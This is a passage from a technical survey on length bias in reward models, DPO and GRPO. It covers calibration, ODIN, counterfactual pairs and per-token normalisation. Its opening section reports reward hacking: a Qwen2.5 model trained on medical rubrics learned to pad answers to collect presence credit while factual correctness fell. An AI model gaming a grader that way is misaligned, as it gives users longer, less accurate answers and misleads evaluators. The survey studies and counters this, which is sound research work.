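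*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list of symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%.

This encourages longer answers. For example, a rubric might give one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no false statements. If an answer has no errors so far, adding a paragraph with a 30% chance of covering a missing fact and a 20% chance of introducing an error would raise the expected score by 0.1 points, even if a reader would rather not take the risk.

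Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on such rubrics. During training, the average length of its medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They then compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Length correlated at 0.525 with meeting presence criteria and at −0.005 with meeting absence criteria. Comparing within prompts mattered because hard prompts lower rubric scores and produce more errors, which had hidden the link between the two in the pooled data.

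The problem persisted with a more accurate training verifier, which agreed with a panel of frontier models on 92% of criteria. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

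These judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, so the fall in factual correctness is stronger evidence of harm than their overall preference. Mahmoud and colleagues also call their evidence correlational because they didn't retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised coverage but lowered scores on criteria written by physicians. The size of both changes depended on which AI judge did the scoring. With one judge, coverage rose by 5.5 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. With another, from the same family as the training verifier, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 8.2.

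Some of the length that rubrics reward is useful. *DistressBench* (2026), which grades replies to people in crisis, found that part of the leading model's margin was associated with length. But clinicians want a reply to include a crisis line, a safety plan and a question about access to means of self-harm, which make it longer. Adjusting for length would remove some of the credit for including them, so the benchmark reports adjusted scores only as a check on the main scores.

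Penalising errors and padding more heavily is a more targeted remedy than penalising length. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), an AI grader reweights the absence criteria under the rule that the penalty for violating one should be at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more presence criteria. In the example above, raising the penalty for a false statement from one point to two would change the extra paragraph's expected value from +0.1 points to −0.1, while a paragraph with no risk of error would still be worth adding.

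## Methods for removing length bias from a reward model

Developers can address length bias by changing the pairs that a reward model learns from, changing what its training optimises, or correcting its scores afterwards. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, one reward model was barely better than guessing. Later methods try to remove the effect of length from the score while keeping everything else the model has learned. This requires them to assume how much of the extra reward for long answers is deserved.

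### Correcting the scores of a finished model

The simplest approach is to subtract the score that an answer would be expected to get for its length alone. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a corrected reward and a bias that depends only on the answer's length ℓ:

$$r(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)+b(\ell)$$

They estimate the bias from a large pool of answers that the reward model has already scored, using the average score at each length. Suppose a reward model compares two answers to the same prompt:

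| Answer | Score | Average score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 150 tokens | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The long answer was ahead by 0.3 points before the correction. Long answers in the pool score 0.6 points higher on average, and subtracting that difference puts this one 0.3 points behind.

This reversal is right only if bias accounts for more than half of the 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues assume that all of it is bias, which means that long and short answers in the pool are equally good on average. If the long answers are better by 0.4 points on average, the bias is only 0.2, and subtracting it would leave the long answer ahead by 0.1. The scores can't show how much of the 0.6 points is bias, because a reward model that rewards useful detail could produce the same averages as one that rewards length.

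The method also makes the same deduction for every prompt. A 400-token answer loses 1.9 points whether the user asked for a tutorial or a date. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for particular kinds of prompt, such as a set in which every prompt asks for a concise answer. They therefore add a constant γ that controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract:

$$\text{corrected difference}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\gamma\,\big(\hat b(\ell_1)-\hat b(\ell_2)\big)$$

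Setting γ = 1 gives the full correction. In the example, the ranking flips once γ exceeds 0.5. The data don't determine γ, so a developer has to choose it using other knowledge about how length relates to quality.

Few answers in a pool have exactly the same length, so a simple average at each length would be noisy. Huang and colleagues instead use locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each length ℓ₀. It chooses the line's intercept and slope to minimise

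$$\sum_j w_j\,(r_j-\beta_0-\beta_1\ell_j)^2,\qquad w_j=\left(1-\left(\frac{|\ell_j-\ell_0|}{d}\right)^{3}\right)^{3}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the farthest answer in the fit, which by default uses the nearest third of the pool. An answer at half that distance has a weight of 0.67. The height of the line at ℓ₀ is the estimated average score. The algorithm then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. It needs no new labels or training and can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

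On RewardBench, this method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.0. A flat penalty of 0.001 points per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points. However, the shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench pairs, so the benchmark favours methods that lower the scores of long answers. Accuracy was highest at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the estimated bias.

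Huang and colleagues also tested whether training with corrected scores produces better policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The table shows results for one of the two reward models they tried. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, which applies its own adjustment for length.

| Starting model | Scores used to choose the pairs | Length-adjusted win rate | Average characters |
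|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 41.8% | 2,404 |
| Llama-3-8B | Flat penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 |
| Llama-3-8B | Local regression | 51.4% | 1,867 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Flat penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Local regression | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The flat penalty achieved most of the improvement. But reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be too large for one and negligible for another. To show this, Huang and colleagues measured how much a language model's win rate changed when they told the model to be concise or verbose. With one reward model as the judge, their measure stayed at 37.8% under the flat penalty but fell to 11.8% with local regression.

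Other methods modify the reward model's internal computation after training. The linear-probe correction described in the previous section removes one direction from the model's activations, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on neurons. The paper measures length in characters and treats paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt's wording as separate biases. Some of these are hard to separate from length because answers with more paragraphs are usually longer.

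### Penalising length during training

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, train a small reward model alongside a larger one. The small model learns the length bias, so the larger one can learn the rest of the preference, and only the larger one's scores go into reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do something similar within a single reward model. They give it two final layers, or heads, that read the same activations. The quality head outputs *r<sup>Q</sup>* and the length head outputs *r<sup>L</sup>*. During training, the sum of the two has to predict people's choices:

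$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=-\log\sigma\big(r^{Q}(x,y_w)+r^{L}(x,y_w)-r^{Q}(x,y_l)-r^{L}(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. A second term makes the length head's scores correlate with length and the quality head's scores uncorrelated with it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L}(x,y)=\big|\rho\big(r^{Q}(x,y),\,\ell(y)\big)\big|-\rho\big(r^{L}(x,y),\,\ell(y)\big)$$

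Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. A third term pushes the heads' weight vectors towards being orthogonal, so that they read different directions in the activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{O}=\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}+\lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_{L}(x,y_w)+\lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_{L}(x,y_l)+\lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_{O}$$

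with both λ set to 1. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both penalties without learning anything, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to rule this out. After training they discard the length head and use only *r<sup>Q</sup>* as the reward.

They trained ODIN on human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs.

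| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality term | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN eliminated the correlation between reward and length with almost no loss of accuracy, but its rankings still matched people's choices far more often when people had chosen the longer answer. ODIN may still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, or the gap may come partly from noise in the labels, as a similar gap could for AI judges.

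ODIN also improved the policies. Eight college students preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers from policies trained with a length penalty, at every length tested. The compared policies had similar average lengths, so a general preference for longer answers can't easily explain the result.

ODIN's penalty uses a linear correlation, which can miss a curved relationship between length and reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. The two then alternate, training for eight steps each. The small network updates its predictions, and the reward model learns to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. In their experiments, reward rose steeply with length for short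 answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A flat penalty per token would therefore be too small for short answers and too large for long ones.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* uses causal regularisation, which penalises the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, so that the reward model treats different groups of answers alike. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that this can force the model to give similar scores to groups that differ in quality. They instead train a small classifier to guess whether the chosen answer is longer, using the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. They also add a penalty to the reward model's loss for any information in that difference that helps the classifier.

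This method only lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, but a Llama 3.1 policy trained with it averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for one trained with a standard Skywork reward model. Its answers on Arena-Hard averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. A reward model can evidently become more useful while its scores still correlate strongly with length, so the remaining correlation is a poor measure of how well a correction worked.

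### When the prompt calls for a long answer

Some prompts deserve long answers, and a method that removes length from every score can't allow for this. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast open-ended requests, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", with specific questions, such as what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT to measure the cost of ignoring this difference:

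| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Wrong when people chose the longer answer | Wrong when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive (Bu and colleagues) | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN both lowered accuracy, and both more than doubled the failure rate on data that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive. They conclude that the two methods overcorrect.

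However, a pair counts as "length-sensitive" here if the annotator chose the longer answer, whether or not the prompt called for one. A rule that always picks the longer answer would get all of these pairs right and all the others wrong, so almost any method that reduces reliance on length will do worse on the length-sensitive pairs. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with their own method and interpreted it as evidence that the reward model had stopped using a shortcut.

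The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of overcorrection, but that fall depends on the test data. The longer answer wins in about 56% of WebGPT pairs, so a model that ignores length loses information that helps predict the labels. In RewardBench, the shorter answer usually wins, and a correction raised accuracy there. Neither result shows whether people chose the longer WebGPT answers because they were better or because they looked more thorough.

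The objection doesn't depend on these figures, since a request for a tutorial plainly needs more text than a request for a date. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. It outputs a weight *p*(*x*), which determines how much the length head counts:

$$r(x,y)=r^{Q}(x,y)+p(x)\,r^{L}(x,y)$$

If the length head scores a long answer 0.5 points above a short one, a weight of 0.8 for a tutorial gives the long answer a bonus of 0.4 points, while a weight of 0.1 for a factual question gives it 0.05. Training keeps ODIN's correlation and orthogonality terms, and also requires the two original heads to predict people's choices both separately and together.

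In the main experiment, this reward model was the most accurate of the four. The advantage over the standard model mostly disappeared in further tests on other datasets and with other base models:

| Test | Standard | Balanced data | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| WebGPT, with Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
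| WebGPT, with Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

The adaptive model beat both other corrections every time, but in three of the four tests it was less accurate than making no correction.

The policies trained on these reward models provide further support for the adaptive method. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy to the standard one in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy in 28%, with the rest ties. The adaptive policy's answers were also shorter, averaging 228 tokens compared with 261, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the result. ODIN's policy roughly tied with the standard one (28% wins, 31% losses), and the balanced-data policy lost to it (25% wins, 45% losses).

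Bu and colleagues tested whether the method adapts by lengthening and shortening answers from four Reddit forums. The adaptive model relied more on length in forums where length correlated more strongly with human ratings. Four forums is a small sample, though, and the prompt head has the same weakness as any other part of a reward model trained on these labels, because it learns where longer answers tend to win regardless of why they win.

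Li and colleagues later retested the adaptive method with Llama 3.1. The resulting policy averaged 63.9% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for the policy trained with the standard reward model and 63.1% for the one trained with Shen and colleagues' method. These benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the policy learned to write longer answers when users wanted them.

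### Building pairs that separate length from content

Developers can add pairs in which length and quality are no longer correlated, instead of restricting what the model learns. RRM, by Liu and colleagues, adds pairs that include answers to other prompts. An answer that fits the prompt should be preferred to one that doesn't, regardless of length. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs don't isolate length, because the content changes too. With counterfactual data augmentation, they ask what the reward would have been if the same content had been shorter, or if different content had been equally long.

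They began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini produce two kinds of rewrite:

- Content-fixed rewrites change an answer's length but keep its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler and repetition.
- Length-fixed rewrites change the content but keep the length roughly the same, for example by replacing correct information or removing details.

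A classifier then checked whether the content-fixed rewrites preserved the original meaning and the length-fixed rewrites changed it. About 940,000 rewritten pairs remained.

Kim and colleagues next look for pairs in which length probably decided the preference. Suppose a reference reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. They replace A with a version that has the same meaning but is as short as B, and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, they count a flip. They also try lengthening B. If more than half of the rewrites of a pair cause a flip, they classify the pair as length-biased. They classified 47% of the pairs this way, though the sample contained only pairs in which the longer answer had won.

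For each length-biased pair, the reward model is trained to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content. This produced about 412,000 training pairs. The weak point is the new label for B, which comes from the reference reward model's preference at equal length and not from a person. The label will be wrong if that model scores content inaccurately or if shortening A removed something useful.

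Retraining an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model with this method raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A score near 50% suggests that the model no longer favours length, but not that it can recognise the better answer. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before retraining and 49.6% for ODIN, so none of these models was much better than guessing.

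The policy trained on the corrected reward model nevertheless won 32.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 28.5% for the policy trained on the original, although its answers were about 45% shorter. After adjusting for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%. Much of the benefit may have come from no longer rewarding padding, since the reward model showed little general ability to judge answers.

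### Teaching the model to recognise length instructions

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. They first showed that the prompt had little effect on ordinary reward models' choices. One model predicted people's choices with 63.0% accuracy. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", its accuracy was 62.2%, and it made the same choice in 89% of cases. The answer people preferred was longer in about 60% of pairs, so length could explain most of this accuracy. When the prompt set a word limit that only one of two similar answers met, reward models did no better than chance.

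One method is to add word limits to prompts and train the reward model to prefer answers that meet them. Cai and colleagues found that this taught the model to follow length instructions but made it worse at judging quality. Their response-conditioned method instead compares the same answer under two prompts.

Suppose the chosen answer to a question has 200 words and the rejected one has 80. For the chosen answer, they create a version of the prompt that asks for at most 100 words. The answer breaks this limit, so it should score higher with the original prompt. The rejected answer meets the limit, so it should score higher with the new prompt than with the original. The loss is

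$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_{\text{broken}},y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_{\text{met}},y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *x*<sub>broken</sub> includes a limit that the answer breaks and *x*<sub>met</sub> one that it meets. The limits can be either a maximum or a minimum. Both scores in each comparison are for the same text, so a general bonus for length cancels out. The model can reduce the loss only by checking whether the answer's length fits the instruction.

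The reward model needs both kinds of comparison. Trained on only the first, it could learn that any word limit lowers the score, and trained on only the second, it could learn that any word limit raises it. When Cai and colleagues removed either kind, accuracy fell to about the level of a standard reward model or below. The full method also trains on the original preference pairs.

GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once with the better answer longer and once with it shorter, so that the test could measure quality judgments separately from length.

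| Base model | Standard | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

ODIN beat the standard model here, although it had lost accuracy in Bu and colleagues' tests. This may be because length was a useful clue in WebGPT but not in the rewritten pairs.

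The rewritten pairs aren't a perfect test of quality. GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen answers by adding relevant details, which may sometimes have made a rejected answer the better one. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o check that rewrites matched the originals in quality, but they note that GPT-4o itself has a length bias.

The method's advantage was smaller in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter response-conditioned reward model won 49% of comparisons with its starting model, compared with 45% for ODIN and 40% for the standard reward model. Its answers were less than half as long as those of the policy trained with the standard reward model.

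To explain why learning to follow word limits should reduce length bias when the prompt has no limit, Cai and colleagues suggest that explicit training helps the model recognize length and separate it from quality. The accuracy results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and Cai and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its extra comparisons cover only stated word limits, so they can't teach the model how long an answer should be when the user doesn't specify a length.

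## Length growth in direct preference optimisation and group-based reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the policy directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so developers who use it can't limit length by correcting the reward model. DPO often lengthens answers too, partly because its training formula adds up a quantity over every token of an answer. In GRPO, the problem comes from dividing by the number of tokens.

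### The reward inside DPO

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy derived earlier. For a given prompt, solving it for the reward of an answer *y* gives

$$r(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\log Z\big)$$

The total *Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares them. The rest is the answer's implicit reward, *r̂*, which depends only on the policy and the starting model. DPO puts it into the same loss that trains a reward model:

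$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has made every token about 1% more likely, a log-ratio of 0.01 per token. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.4 for a 400-token answer. The longer answer's reward is 0.3 higher, although the gain per token is the same in both.

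In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this sum makes DPO learn more from long chosen answers than from short ones. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so a chosen answer of 400 tokens contributes four times as many terms to the update as one of 100. But a long rejected answer also contributes more terms, which push its probability down. The sum therefore seems to amplify a length bias already in the data more than it creates one.

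Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reply in effect that the two cases don't cancel, because making a long rejected answer less likely need not make the short chosen one more likely. They also derive that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the longer answer, which is usually less probable. That holds for raw probabilities, but training updates the model's weights, and a given change in the weights moves a small probability by proportionally less, which cancels the extra sensitivity. The paper's experiments are better evidence than this derivation.

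*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the raw sum penalises verbosity because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. DPO offsets this penalty by comparing each answer's log-probability with the one the starting model gives it, so before training every answer has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its length.

### How much DPO lengthens answers

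In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's conversations and on Reddit summaries. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO policies wrote answers that were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β, which let the policy move further from its starting point, gave longer answers.

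Park and colleagues then examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They interpret this as the policy exploiting a reward outside the range of its training data, as happens in RLHF. However, some of the correlation would be expected even if nothing had gone wrong. When the policy samples a token, the expected log-ratio is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer samples tend to accumulate more implicit reward.

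Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty adds one term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign because it already accounts for the preference for longer answers, so the policy doesn't have to learn it. With α = 0.01 and a chosen answer 300 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is 3, which lowers the pair's weight in the first update from 0.5 to about 0.05. If the chosen answer is 300 tokens shorter, the weight rises to about 0.95.

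GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the regulariser shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rate. A large β also keeps answers short, but it does so by keeping the whole policy close to the starting model. At equal answer length, regularised policies with a smaller β had higher win rates than policies that relied on a large β alone, by close to 20% for conversations and 15% for summaries.

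Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers to the conversation prompts in the first tenth of an epoch and reached its best win rate in that time. After that, the answers got longer but the win rate didn't improve. The regularised run kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

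### Changing how the tokens count

Other methods leave out the explicit penalty and change the sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace it with an average and drop the starting model from the formula:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

SimPO also requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin. Because it has no starting model to compare against, summing token log-probabilities instead of averaging them would put long answers at a disadvantage, and training would have to inflate their probabilities when they were chosen. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, a Mistral 7B model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

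Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, keeps DPO's ratios but counts all of the shorter answer's tokens and an equal number drawn at random from the longer one. Liu, Bai and colleagues' length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO) counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a factor α between 0 and 1. A hybrid, length-normalised DPO, averages DPO's log-ratios. The table applies each rule to the earlier example, a pair of answers with 100 and 400 tokens and a log-ratio of 0.01 per token.

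| Method | What counts towards the reward | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every log-ratio | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| DPO with length regulariser | Every log-ratio, with a separate length term in the loss | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| SamPO | 100 log-ratios from each answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | The first 100 log-ratios in full, half of each later one | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | The average log-ratio | 0.05 | 0.05 |
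| SimPO | The average log-probability | Equal if the averages are equal | Equal if the averages are equal |

Lu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the sum. They split the public UltraFeedback dataset into 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each set. On the pairs with shorter chosen answers, DPO lowered the model's average on five benchmarks from 49.7% to 40.6% and its score for following precise instructions from 37.2% to 6.0%. SamPO on the same pairs left the average at 49.7% and the instruction score at 33.9%. On the pairs with longer chosen answers, the two methods scored about the same. The sum clearly affects what DPO learns, although this test measured accuracy and not the length of the resulting answers.

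Liu, Bai and colleagues compared the methods on length. The table gives the average number of tokens per AlpacaEval answer and the length-adjusted win rate for two of their six starting models.

| Method | Llama-2-13B, base version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 220 tokens, 6.6% | 326 tokens, 38.3% |
| DPO | 266, 6.7% | 393, 40.2% |
| DPO with length regulariser | 198, 7.6% | 318, 41.1% |
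| SimPO | 246, 7.3% | 374, 39.1% |
| SamPO | 259, 8.8% | 368, 40.8% |
| LD-DPO | 208, 10.4% | 308, 44.0% |

SimPO and SamPO undid only part of the growth here, while the regulariser and LD-DPO undid all of it. The ranking may favour LD-DPO, because its developers tried ten values of α but list a single setting for each rival method. The best α for the three chat models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens (α = 0) gave worse results, which suggests that those tokens contained some of what people valued in the longer answers.

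Averaging the reward over response length can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on Anthropic's conversations, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. One SimPO answer was just "Sure!", where the preferred answer had offered to send some links.

DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it made them 21% longer in Liu, Bai and colleagues' experiment, left their length unchanged in Lu and colleagues', and made them 3% shorter in Meng and colleagues'. Meng and colleagues had the model write its own training pairs, which may explain their result, but the other two teams used UltraFeedback's existing answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's answers didn't get longer because the model had already been through extensive preference training.

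### Which forms developers use now

Length-normalised DPO has become a common choice for open models. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) follows *Tulu 3*'s recommendation for six further open models, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) builds a new method on the same loss. The summed form is also still used. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) uses it for standard DPO runs and the normalised form for an OLMo 2 model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the summed form as more common in production but gives no figures.

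Averaging may matter less than the SimPO ablation suggested. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats averaging as an aid to stable training and reports that SimPO without it reaches a length-adjusted win rate of 30.5% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues reported 19.1% without averaging and 32.1% with it.

Averaging does not guarantee short answers either. The 500-word Tülu 3 reply in the first section came from a model trained with length-normalised DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a length bias in its unfiltered preference data and describes adding length control at the DPO stage. This made answers much shorter and reduced benchmark performance somewhat at that stage, but reinforcement learning then ran more reliably and produced a better final model.

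In September 2026, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi reported in *BA-DPO* that ordinary DPO still lengthened answers when they trained models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on MultiPref. Their method learns, together with the policy, a number for how strongly each annotator favours the longer answer, counting an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. If an annotator's learned preference for length helps explain a choice, that pair affects the policy less. Park and colleagues' regulariser works in a similar way, but BA-DPO learns the strength of the correction from the data. The method removed about half of the lengthening with no loss in judged quality.

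Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. The labels can show how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not how much bias they all share. Raising every annotator's bias by the same amount, and lowering the reward for length to match, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether a long answer deserves its reward or all the annotators overrate it. By default, their method keeps the starting model's rate of long answers, but a developer can set a different target. They call the choice of target a normative decision, which the labels do not determine.

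### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the average of its group, the answers sampled for the same prompt:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each step, the objective is the group's average of

$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

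where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Suppose half the answers to a maths problem are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The advantages are then +1 and −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001, a tenth as much. For right answers the effect reverses, and the shorter one gets more encouragement per token.

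Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that GRPO shouldn't divide by response length, because the exact gradient of the expected reward gives every token the full advantage regardless of length. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum output length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly every answer gets right or nearly every answer gets wrong.

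"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide each response's loss by its length, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths with each method. With GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off and wrong answers on five benchmarks were substantially shorter, while accuracy was similar. Length still rose along with reward early in Dr. GRPO training, so the division by length doesn't account for all of the growth.

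Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same fault in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula does not divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Some of the length growth in earlier RLHF experiments may therefore have come from the code rather than the reward model.

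Other experiments support the explanation, some more strongly than others. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that the version that learned from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs. In *R²PO* (2026), further GRPO training lengthened incorrect answers to school maths problems from 281 to 295 tokens while correct answers stayed at 212, but the result comes from only 100 problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also finds that incorrect answers are longer than correct ones under GRPO, but this alone is weak evidence because harder problems lead to both longer working and more mistakes.

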